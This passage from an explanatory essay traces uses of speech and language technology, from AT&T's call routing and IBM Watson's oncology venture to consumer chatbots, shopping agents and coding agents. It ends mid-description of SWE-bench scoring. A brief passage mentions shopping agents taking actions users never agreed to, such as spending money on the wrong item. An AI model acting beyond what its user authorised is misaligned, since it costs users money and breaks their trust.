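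But the word error rate treats all words alike. If someone says "Do not book the flight please", losing "please" and losing "not" both count as one error in six. A score on recorded speech also doesn't show how the public will behave. *An approach to automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech* (Poza, de la Torre and colleagues, 1991) describes a telephone news service in Spain that performed substantially worse than in the laboratory, mainly because callers spoke fluently when the system needed separate words. In 1997, Rabiner wrote that there was still no objective measure of a whole spoken dialogue that combined whether callers got what they wanted, how long it took and how often they had to correct the machine.

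Levinson argued in *Speech Recognition Technology* that steady improvement would not bring machines up to human performance, and that researchers should put more effort into basic science and less into selling a deficient technology too early. AT&T's savings suggest that a deficient technology was worth selling for some tasks, but they have little bearing on whether it would ever transcribe a conversation.

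### Transcription in 2026

In the early 1990s AT&T's relay service for deaf customers still needed an operator to type what the hearing person said, because no recogniser could follow unrestricted conversation. In 2026 ordinary phones caption calls as people talk, and office software transcribes whole meetings. Pierce was partly right about what this would take, since modern recognisers learn much about language as well as sound, and use that knowledge to guess unclear words.

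Speech recognisers still make mistakes with unfamiliar names, people talking at once, noisy rooms, and accents that were rare in their training data. Some also invent text. A recogniser that writes one word at a time chooses each word partly from the sound and partly from the preceding words, so during a pause, when there is little sound to go on, it may write a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. AT&T's 1992 system had a model of background sound and called an operator when it found no command. A doctor reading an automatic transcript of a consultation may be unable to tell that a sentence about the patient's medication was invented during a silence, unless the software keeps the recording and the doctor plays it back.

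## Medical question answering, from IBM Watson to chatbots

AT&T's telephone service called an operator whenever it could not recognize a command. Watson, a computer that IBM built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had a similar rule and answered only when its confidence was fairly high. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, watched Watson beat two human champions at IBM's research laboratory on 14 January 2011. The match aired on television a month later and made headlines around the world. IBM began moving Watson into health care the same year, according to the trade magazine MM+M, and Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, called the effort the company's "moon shot".

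### How Watson answered a clue

On the show, the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, explain how the computer handled a clue such as "Chile shares its longest land border with this country":

1. It analysed the clue to find out what kind of answer it needed, in this case a country.
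2. It searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, and extracted several hundred candidate answers, including Argentina and Bolivia. It had no internet connection during play.
3. It ran quick tests on the candidates and kept about 100.
4. It searched again for passages that mentioned each remaining candidate along with words from the clue, and more than 50 small programs scored this evidence. Bolivia did well on popularity, because the news often covered its border dispute with Chile. Argentina did better on geography, on how closely the passages matched the clue, and on the reliability of the sources.
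5. It merged duplicates, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined all the scores into an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. Argentina came first.
6. It pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the top answer was high enough.

No single scoring program was reliable. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counted matching words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. Another, which compared the grammar of the two sentences, favoured Nixon because Nixon had received the pardon. IBM set the weight of each score by running Watson on thousands of old clues with known answers.

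In the last step, Watson decides whether to bet on its answer. If its chance of being right about an $800 clue is *p*, its expected gain from answering is 800*p* − 800(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive when *p* is above one half. (The best threshold also depended on the state of the game.) This rule works only if the confidence estimates are good. Ferrucci and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that each have the right answer to 40 clues in 100. If the first system's confidence estimates are unrelated to whether its answers are right, and it answers half the clues, it gets 20 right and 30 wrong. If the second system's estimates perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, it gets 40 right and 10 wrong on the same number of clues. By 2010 Watson could attempt 70 percent of clues and get about 85 percent of those right.

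### What the quiz had and the clinic lacked

Each *Jeopardy!* clue was short and complete and had one accepted answer, which was usually somewhere in published text. IBM could check Watson's replies immediately, and Watson could skip a clue without losing points.

An oncologist treating a 73-year-old with lung cancer may have several defensible options. The relevant facts are scattered through a medical record, and the doctor has to choose even when unsure. Most importantly, the doctor has no known correct answer to check the choice against. The doctor learns how the patient fared on the chosen treatment, often years later, but never how the same patient would have fared on another one.

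IBM's own research had shown how much Watson's software depended on questions with known answers. In 2008 the team tried it on questions from TREC, a series of public tests for question-answering programs. These questions were simpler in form than the quiz's clues, but the software got only about 35 percent right. After the team added components made for TREC and retrained the ranking on TREC questions with known answers, it got more than 60 percent right. Ferrucci and colleagues reasonably took this as evidence that the software could adapt to a new field. But the method needed questions from that field with answers everyone accepted, which oncology could not provide.

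### The MD Anderson project

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was one of IBM's first partners. In October 2013 the two announced the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system to help doctors make clinical decisions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. Lynda Chin, who led the project, later described its obstacles to the health news site STAT, whose investigation Scientific American also published as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to read medical records, which contained acronyms, errors and personal shorthand. The team then had too few patients for Watson to learn from, because even 10,000 people with lung cancer is a small number once researchers divide them into groups that respond differently to treatment.

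University auditors reviewed the project's purchasing and reported in early 2017 that the project had cost $62.1 million, including about $39 million paid to IBM. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that MD Anderson had skirted the university's procurement rules. Fees were consistently just below the level that required board approval, according to DOTmed, and the hospital had spent $11.59 million in pledged donations it had not yet received. Fierce Biotech quotes the auditors' finding that as of September 2016 the system was "not in clinical use" and no one had tried it outside MD Anderson.

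The goal also kept changing. CIO reports that the project began with myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of blood disorders, and then grew considerably. Engadget (2017) adds that the emphasis moved from leukaemia to lung cancer, and that the payments did not depend on meeting tangible goals. In 2016 the hospital replaced its medical records software, and nobody adapted Watson to the new software.

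IBM told reporters that the project had been a success and MD Anderson could probably have put it into use. That is hard to reconcile with IBM's agreement with the university, which described the system as not ready for clinical use and prohibited using it to treat patients. Still, the auditors were examining contracts, and Engadget notes that doctors who saw the system were impressed, so we can learn little from the audit about the quality of Watson's advice. It is better evidence of a weakness in how the hospital bought the system, since the hospital could keep paying for years without anyone having to define a good result.

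### Advice from one hospital

IBM's commercial product, Watson for Oncology, came from a separate partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A nurse or doctor entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into green ("recommended"), orange ("for consideration") and red ("not recommended"). Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

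The STAT reporters found that the product worked quite differently from the quiz player. It searched the literature only for articles to show beside its recommendations. The recommendations came from a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors, who had trained it on the treatments they preferred. The training did not use information about which patients had lived longer.

STAT watched three of these doctors teach Watson what to advise when bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder at that stage seldom cured anyone. The radiation oncologist said they did not have a randomised trial to support every decision and did not know whether an option without evidence should be marked green. They chose colours anyway, because the software required them. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" based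 on vast experience.

That is a fair defence of the advice, and a less experienced doctor might well want to know what Sloan Kettering would do. But some customers did not realise they were buying Sloan Kettering's opinion. A lung specialist at a Florida hospital told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation". The head of a New Jersey hospital group thought the system could identify which treatments had worked best around the world.

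In 2018 STAT reported on internal slides from the previous summer, in which IBM's deputy health chief blamed Watson's bad recommendations on its training. According to the slides, the trainers had used a small number of "synthetic", or invented, cases and relied on a few specialists for each cancer. Watson had suggested a drug that can worsen bleeding for a patient with severe bleeding, though Sloan Kettering said this patient was hypothetical. IBM maintained that the recommendations were based on data from real patients (Advisory Board, 2018). STAT's earlier account suggests that the training used both kinds of case, since the doctors planned to follow the bladder session with others that used real cases from their hospital.

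### Agreement with doctors as a measure

To find out whether Watson helped patients, researchers would have had to randomly assign patients to doctors with and without it, then follow them for years. IBM did not run such a trial, and a South Korean researcher told STAT that regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require one. Instead, hospitals compared Watson's advice with the decisions of their own tumour boards, the groups of specialists who meet to plan treatment. These comparisons needed only some patient records and a few weeks. The review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* shows that researchers had judged other cancer advice systems the same way.

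The results varied widely. Most of the figures below come from a summary in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*. The Chinese figure for stomach cancer comes from *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019).

| Cancer | India | Thailand | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 96.4% | 91% | 96.9% |
| Breast | 93% | 76% | 79% |
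| Colon | 81% | 89% (with rectal) | 89.1% (stage II only) |
| Stomach | no figure | 78% | 21.8% |

In Denmark, doctors at one hospital agreed with Watson in only about 33 percent of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it.

Results also differed between studies of the same type of cancer. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reports 66.9 percent agreement for 175 patients, while *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91 percent for 250 patients at a Shanghai hospital.

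Watson's measured agreement with doctors depends on whether only its green ratings count or its orange ones do too. Choi and colleagues compared Watson with the tumour board at a large South Korean hospital for 65 people with advanced stomach cancer. Watson rated the board's choice green for 27 of them (41.5 percent) and either green or orange for 57 (87.7 percent). *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies, seven of which gave full details. Among the 1,738 patients in those seven, Watson rated the doctors' choice green for 55 percent, orange for 29 percent and red for 10 percent, and did not list it for the other 6 percent. Agreement was therefore 55 percent counting only green, and 84 percent counting orange as well. Most of the nine studies did not report keeping doctors from seeing Watson's answer before they chose,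 and seeing it first could have raised agreement.

Choi and colleagues also looked at why the green option and the board's choice differed for the other 38 patients. For half of them, the board wanted to follow surgery with the drug S-1, which is routine in Korea but not in the United States. Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and three refused an expensive drug that their national insurance did not cover. Few of these disagreements look like medical mistakes by either side, and most reflect Watson's training in New York.

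Even a very high agreement rate would not show that patients benefited. Suppose Watson and a tumour board agree on 90 patients in 100. Those 90 get the treatment they would have had anyway, so any medical benefit has to come from the other 10. The agreement rate is 90 percent whether Watson was right about all 10 or wrong about all 10, and it would fall each time Watson recommended a better treatment than the board did.

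Some studies examined patients' prognosis as well as agreement between Watson and doctors. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this retrospectively for stomach cancer in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*. Differences in prognosis are hard to interpret because doctors probably depart from standard treatment more often when a patient is frail or has a complicated history, and those patients tend to do worse whatever treatment they receive.

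Agreement with specialists means more at a hospital that has none. Doctors at a hospital in Bangkok who had trained Watson on their local guidelines saw little point in having it repeat them. But at a hospital in the capital of Mongolia, a manager told STAT, generalists with little or no cancer training followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. This looks like a good niche in Church and Hovy's sense. However, the manager's company was the hospital's majority owner, and generalists who follow nearly every suggestion are unlikely to catch a bad one.

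### IBM's defence and the sale

John Kelly, a senior vice president at IBM, replied to the critics in an August 2018 statement, which Healthcare Innovation published as *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*. He wrote that IBM's cancer tools were in use at 230 hospitals and health organisations and had reached 84,000 patients. He also said that research and doctors' feedback had repeatedly shown that Watson helped oncologists make better decisions, calling the answer "a resounding 'yes.'"

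These figures cover three products, including one that matched patients to clinical trials and one that analysed tumour genes. Kelly described two examples in detail, both involving the gene product. The Department of Veterans Affairs had extended its contract, and researchers in North Carolina had found that Watson identified mutations people had missed, and that doctors might act on, in 32 percent of patients. The North Carolina result is better evidence of a use than any agreement rate, because it measures what Watson added to the work of human experts. It does not show whether those patients lived longer, and it has little bearing on Watson for Oncology.

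Watson also had practical uses, though they were more modest than the revolution in cancer care that IBM had advertised. Doctors told STAT that Watson saved them time searching the literature. A doctor in India said that the tumour board could discuss only one case in six, and that Watson could give an opinion on the others within seconds. In a South Korean hospital, junior doctors used the survival rates on Watson's screen to challenge their seniors. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, dismissed calls for a randomised trial by asking whether anyone had run one for parachutes. But going without Watson was far less dangerous than jumping without a parachute, because patients still had an oncologist.

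In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The business consisted largely of health databases, drug information and medical imaging software, for which hospitals, insurers and researchers had long-established uses.

### The Oxford experiment

Language models have since passed medical exams, and many people now ask them for medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, studied whether asking chatbots for advice helped people.

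Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about everyday situations, such as a sudden severe headache. The scenarios included irrelevant details, as a patient's own story would. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, choosing from five options that ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a sensible person should consider.

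The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all leading models of 2024. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person handled up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. A list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, even if the others were wrong.

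When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which means about 47 percent of that group succeeded if a third of the chatbot users did. There was no clear difference between chatbot users and the control group in choosing the right course of action. Overall, people chose correctly about 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

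The conversations show where the information was lost. The table gives the share of cases in which each model mentioned at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | Talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

So roughly a quarter of the cases were lost before the model made a useful suggestion. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made errors of their own. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

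In a still larger share of cases, about a third, the model named a relevant condition but the person left it out of the final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. People listed 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they chose little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Watson had attached a tested confidence estimate to each answer, but these users had to judge the models' confidence from the tone of the prose. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

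### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

The researchers also tried two cheaper tests to see whether either would have predicted these results. One was a set of 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while people using it succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. An exam question sets out the important facts in one paragraph and offers a few answers to choose from, so a model can do well without having to draw the facts out of anyone or persuade anyone to accept its answer.

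The other test replaced the participants with a second language model, which played a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient chose the right course of action in either all ten runs or none. How well simulated patients named conditions in a scenario did not predict how well people would. A language model that has read the whole scenario probably describes the symptoms more completely than a worried person would and recognises a good answer more quickly.

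The experiment has limits. The participants were healthy volunteers who were paid £2.25 each and had nothing at stake. Someone with a real headache can notice new symptoms and may keep trying for longer. Getting to the right place for treatment also matters more than naming the condition, and on that measure the chatbots did no detectable harm. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger.

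Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it unclear whether people using them will do better. More medical knowledge seems unlikely to help much, since the models of 2024 already had nearly all the knowledge the scenarios required. Better conversation could help more. Doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient would not think to mention. A model that did this reliably, then gave one clear instruction about where to seek care, could recover much of the accuracy the participants lost, but only a test with real people would show whether it did.

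Medical training does not remove the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Drafting the doctor's notes

Doctors have meanwhile adopted language models for a less ambitious task, writing notes on patient visits. With the patient's consent, a phone or computer records the conversation. A speech recogniser transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note under the usual headings, such as symptoms, examination and treatment plan. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it.

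Bean and colleagues cite research in which clinical documents written by language models were rated as good as or better than doctors' own. These ratings do not show whether doctors save time, since that depends on how long they spend checking and correcting each draft.

Drafting notes is a more modest aim than IBM's, but a good result is much easier to define. The note should match the visit and take less time to write. The doctor who checks the draft was at the visit, and so has a great advantage over the Oxford participants, who could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The work resembles post-editing, except that the doctor compares the draft with their memory of the visit instead of a source text.

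A doctor's memory is an imperfect check on a draft. An invented symptom is visible to a doctor who reads the draft, but an omission is harder to spot because the doctor has to remember what the patient said. A doctor who reads the draft before seeing the next patient will probably remember a mention of a penicillin allergy, but one who signs twenty drafts at the end of the day may not.

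## Voice assistants and messaging bots

Voice assistants reached a mass market with tasks such as playing a song, where the user notices a mistake at once and loses a few seconds. A doctor, by contrast, has to read a draft note carefully to find its mistakes. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon launched Alexa, the assistant in its Echo speakers, in 2014. Both companies hoped people would use their assistants for much more than tasks of this kind.

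### From a spoken request to a program

Suppose someone says "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes." An assistant of the 2010s dealt with this roughly as follows:

1. The speaker detected its name and sent the rest of the sound to Amazon's computers, where a speech recogniser turned it into text.
2. Another program compared the text with a fixed list of intents, which are the kinds of request the assistant can carry out, such as setting a timer or playing music. It picked the likeliest.
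3. Each intent had slots for the details. A timer needs a length, so the program looked for one and found "ten minutes". If it had found none, it would have asked.
4. The assistant started the timer program and spoke a reply that someone had written in advance.

Developers gave each intent a list of sample phrasings, and the assistant learned to recognise similar ones, so "Start a ten-minute timer" would also work. It might not recognise "The pasta has to come out in ten minutes" as a request for a timer, as a person would, because the sentence doesn't mention a timer or ask for anything. "Set a timer for a soft-boiled egg" would match the right intent but leave the duration slot empty, so the user would have to supply the number of minutes.

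Outside developers published tens of thousands of added abilities, which Amazon called skills. To use one, a customer generally had to know that it existed, say its name, and phrase the request in a way its developer had anticipated. This was the old problem of habitability, made worse because the speaker had no screen to list the options. Evans pointed out in *Unbundling AI* that Alexa could report cricket scores only because someone at Amazon had built a module for cricket scores.

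### Facebook's bots and M

Typed assistants also boomed after April 2016, when Facebook opened Messenger, its chat app with 900 million users, to other companies' bots. Fortune (2016) reported that these would take orders, deliver personalised news and answer customers' questions. Developers built 33,000 in the first six months, according to Business Standard's *Why AI-based chatbots are failing worldwide*, which also quotes an industry analyst, Xiaofeng Wang: "Most chatbots fail because companies don't clearly define their purpose." Wang thought that companies made the scope of their bots too broad and generic, which closely matches the argument that language models lack clear uses.

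Facebook was also testing its own assistant, M, which it had announced in August 2015. About 2,000 people had access, according to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018). They could ask for practically anything, and some ordered piñatas for colleagues' birthdays. Weinberg reports in *Behind Facebook's Messenger Missteps* that human workers did most of the work. Facebook expected its software to learn from the requests until it could take over. Its researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of queries before it could book a restaurant by itself, then raised the estimate to many millions. If 2,000 people had each booked one table a week, M would have collected about 100,000 bookings a year, so even one million would have taken about ten years.

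Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018. The company told CNNMoney that its aim had been "to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant" (*Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant*, 2018). Wang's diagnosis fits M's open-ended offer, but it does not explain M's trouble with booking restaurants. That task was clearly defined, and the software was not good enough to do it.

### What the 70 percent counted

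Writers on chatbots often mention that Facebook's bots "failed 70 percent of the time". The figure seems to come from Weinberg's *How Messenger and “M” Are Shifting Gears*, a February 2017 article in the technology publication The Information. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate*, which explains the figure most clearly, the bots taken together could fulfil only 30 percent of requests without a person stepping in.

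Later accounts altered the claim. Dice's *Bots* quotes the article as saying that bots fulfilled 30 percent of requests "with human agents", which must be a slip for "without". Business Standard attributed the figure to Facebook itself, although Facebook had not replied to MediaPost's request for confirmation. A 2026 Reuters report gave about 70 percent as the share of M's tasks that people had carried out.

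The figure therefore measures how often a bot needed help, not how often a customer left without getting what they asked for. AT&T's telephone service could have saved money while completing only 30 percent of calls, as long as it passed the rest to an operator promptly, because AT&T was already paying operators to take those calls. M, by contrast, invited requests that nobody at Facebook had handled before, charged nothing for them, and gave most of them to staff.

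Some retailers gave up on Messenger bots. The clothing company Everlane, one of the first partners, went back to email, according to Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot*. Facebook meanwhile moved towards buttons. Weinberg describes a plan to show them in chats between friends when the software detected that someone might want to book a table or buy tickets. In The Register's *Confirmed* (2017), Syd Lawrence, whose company builds bots, said that such tools "can be really useful and powerful" once people stop treating them as artificial intelligence.

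According to that article's headline, the change made the bots work. If so, they improved because their job became narrower, as the argument about clear uses would predict. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes largely from someone who sells bots. Buttons also remove the need to interpret free text, so a bot that improved after the change may have had an easier task as well as a clearer one.

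### What people asked Alexa to do

Alexa reached far more people than M. According to Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?*, Alexa handled about a billion interactions a week in 2018, most of them simple requests for music or the weather. Fortune (2022) described a household that used its Echo in a similar way, for music, timers and parcel updates.

More recent figures from Japan show how long these habits last. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a Japanese news report, covers the launch there of *Alexa+*, the new version of Alexa built on language models. Amazon's Mai Maruyama told the audience that Japanese customers had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years. In the latest year they had used it to control lights, air conditioners and other appliances more than 2.6 billion times, and had played 520 million hours of music on Echo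 devices. If each appliance command took one request, these commands made up about a quarter of an average year's interactions. Maruyama said the ways people use Alexa keep expanding, but nine years after it arrived in Japan, the only uses with figures were music and appliance control.

Amazon sold most Echo devices at cost, and one internal document said it wanted to make money "when people use our devices", according to an earlier report summarized in Slashdot's *Amazon Alexa Is a 'Colossal Failure'*. Customers were supposed to shop by voice, but few wanted to buy a product without seeing a picture or reading reviews. Amazon also let customers order a Domino's pizza or an Uber through Alexa, but this did not make up the losses.

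The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Slashdot reproduces a former senior employee's comment from the article: "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer." The $25 billion includes losses on Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells, so Alexa's share is unknown. Popular Science puts the business's 2018 loss at almost $5 billion. If Alexa had caused all of it, each interaction that year would have cost Amazon a little under 10 cents.

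### Wide sales and narrow use

People who call Alexa a failure usually mean these losses, while Amazon points to its sales. Alfaro's *The Amazon Echo Is Dying of Success* quotes a spokeswoman who called the hundreds of millions of devices sold "the best measure of success". Both views can be right, because a product can sell widely even if each owner uses it for only a few things.

The argument about clear uses conflates these outcomes. It implies that people who can't tell what a system is for will either not buy it or buy it and give it up. Alexa's owners bought it and kept using it for years. Setting a timer with wet hands is also a very clear use, and it meets most of Church and Hovy's conditions for a niche, since it is quick, cheap for the user and easy to check. But Alexa lacked a use that would bring in enough money to cover its costs. Amazon knew exactly which use it wanted, but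 customers didn't take it up. Low prices also make the sales weaker evidence than they seem, because someone may buy a speaker sold at cost just to play the radio.

The skills fit the argument better. Customers can't want a skill they have never heard of, and they have little reason to search for new uses when a cheap speaker already has three familiar ones.

### From few answers to any answer

In *Unbundling AI*, Evans wrote that the older assistants solved half of the problem. Machine learning let people ask anything, but the assistants could answer only "10 or 20 or 50 things", each built by hand. A language model will answer nearly anything, so users have to decide whether to rely on the answer. As with databases, they also lose the refusals that used to show them a system's limits.

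Evans also doubted that better answers would be enough, because conversation is a poor way to do many jobs and an empty text box doesn't show users what they can ask. He compared the box to an empty spreadsheet. Excel now opens with a choice of templates because new users had the same problem there.

Modern assistants use a language model in place of the fixed list of intents, and they have fewer hand-built modules, though they still need some. The model receives the request along with descriptions of the programs it may use. It chooses which to call, fills in the details and uses the result to choose the next step. It can infer that someone cooking pasta needs a timer, but it still needs a timer program to set one. To book a table, it needs either a connection to the restaurant's booking system or the ability to use the restaurant's website as a person would.

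Amazon has rolled out Alexa+ quickly. Rijo (2026) reported in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* that by August 2026 every Fire TV device in the United States had it and the volume of conversation had nearly doubled. In October, Hively (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that all Prime members could use it free. More conversation may mean that people are asking for more things, or that they need more turns to find the same film. The 40% increase in choosing the top result is a somewhat better sign that the assistant is useful, though people may choose it because they trust the assistant more than they should. Apple turned to Google's Gemini models to rebuild Siri.

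### Errands in 2026

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. It is an agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task of several steps, such as finding and booking a flight. On a call on 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. He added that a quarter of them used it daily and that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports from the same call that tasks involving email and calendars were also popular. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, do similar errands. On 2 December, they became available to subscribers paying $20 a month.

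Muse users are evidently willing to buy things through an assistant, as Alexa's owners were not. One likely reason is that a phone shows the product before the agent buys it. However, the figures come from the seller and cover only the first six weeks of a free product, and a few expensive purchases can raise an average. Setting up an account is also weak evidence of use. Within weeks of the launch, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that just over 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one instruction.

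The best evidence on success comes from the payments company Visa, which gave 22 AI agents 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. The customer, also an AI agent, had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them. For a television, these might include a 30-day return window and compatibility with a child's games console. The shopping agent had to ask about the rest within a reasonable time, then buy something that met them all. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded about 57 percent of the time. The best two, from Google and Meta, reached 82 percent, and OpenAI's came sixth with 64 percent. No whole number of successes out of 15 comes to 82 percent, so the scores probably include repeated runs or partial credit.

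The design is good because it tests whether the agent can draw out what the customer has not said, which the chatbots in the Oxford medical experiment did badly. But the Oxford researchers also found that simulated patients did much better than real people. A simulated shopper starts with a complete list that never changes, so real customers may do worse, although they can look at a photograph of the television and reject it.

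Choosing the right product is only part of an errand. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* described trying Muse on three basic errands during its launch week. Muse had trouble with all three because of password sharing, connecting apps one by one, and a checkout that did not go through, not because of the model's reasoning. In PYMNTS's *Visa Says Payment Choice Keeps High-Value Shoppers at Checkout*, a Visa executive estimates that agents using websites designed for people fail before completing a purchase about 70 percent of the time. Only about 15 percent of merchants have catalogues that a program can read reliably. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for agents to deal with businesses directly, which would replace the website with something closer to a form.

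An agent can also take actions the user never agreed to. Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) scores assistants separately on whether they do this and whether they finish the job. Wajo's own assistant finished 71 percent of tasks and scored 94 percent for trust. These results deserve some suspicion because Wajo was grading its own product, and the accompanying chart places Muse by judgement, without a test. Separate scores are still useful, because a buyer who knows only the completion rate can't tell an agent that stops and asks from one that spends $200 on the wrong thing.

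Meta made it harder for people to learn what Muse could do. When Muse telephoned businesses, some hung up on hearing an AI. *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026) reports that in September Meta gave half of its employees a version that quietly passed calls to human contractors. Some tests suggested that people could complete 95 to 98 percent of calls, more than the AI could. Employees objected to the risk to private information, and a Meta vice president admitted that starting without proper disclosure had been a mistake and said the company had withdrawn the feature for the time being. AT&T's callers could hear when an operator came on the line, but if a contractor booked a Muse user's haircut, the user would have thought that the software could do it and might next have trusted it with a call to the bank.

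## Writing software with language models

Evans has called programming the clearest success for language models since 2024. Programming is a broad task, unlike translating weather bulletins, because a program can do anything from drawing a map to running a payroll. But programmers had spent decades developing ways to check each other's work, and these are also suited to checking code written by language models.

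The most useful is the automatic test, a small program that checks another program. Suppose an online shop has a function that takes a percentage off a price. A test for it might read:

```
assert discounted_price(200, 10) == 180
```

A programmer can write a test to check that a shop's code takes 10 percent off 200 and gets 180. If the code gets another number, the test fails and the programmer sees which line caused it. A large project may have thousands of tests that run after every change. A language model can also run them, read the error message and try again, and AI companies can use tests to score a model's attempts during training. No comparable program can check whether a translated sentence is right.

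Models could also learn from the vast amount of code on public websites, which often appears beside explanations in English. Programmers can read the code a model writes, whereas many managers who query a database can't read SQL. Version-control software keeps earlier versions of a project, so a programmer can undo a bad change in seconds. But it can't restore customer records that a faulty program has deleted, so someone still has to notice the mistake in time.

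This use needed no Bricklin to discover it. The engineers who build language models write code themselves, so they already knew the chore.

### From finishing a line to finishing a task

GitHub Copilot, an early product, used an OpenAI model to suggest code to programmers as they typed, and they could reject a bad suggestion after little more than a glance. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those using Copilot finished 56 percent faster. The task was unusually favourable to Copilot, because models had probably been trained on many such servers and the programmers could see the tests their code had to pass.

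By 2025 many programmers were using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A programmer might ask one to fix a bug that lets people register a username ending in a line break. The agent searches the project for the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, tries again if any fail, and reports what it did. The programmer may then read the changed code, or only the report.

In February, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Claude Code accounted for about 4 percent of the changes saved to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That figure excludes all other AI coding tools. METR also found that a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even when offered $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. Use of Codex grew rapidly in the first half of the year.

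### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

For about a year and a half, AI companies measured their coding agents mainly on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable version of an earlier benchmark. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. Users report faults as "issues", and the maintainers who run each project decide whether to merge a proposed fix into the official version.

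The username bug is one of the 500 problems. It comes from Django, a set of tools for building websites. The benchmark scores a model's solution as follows:

1. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. It edits the code.
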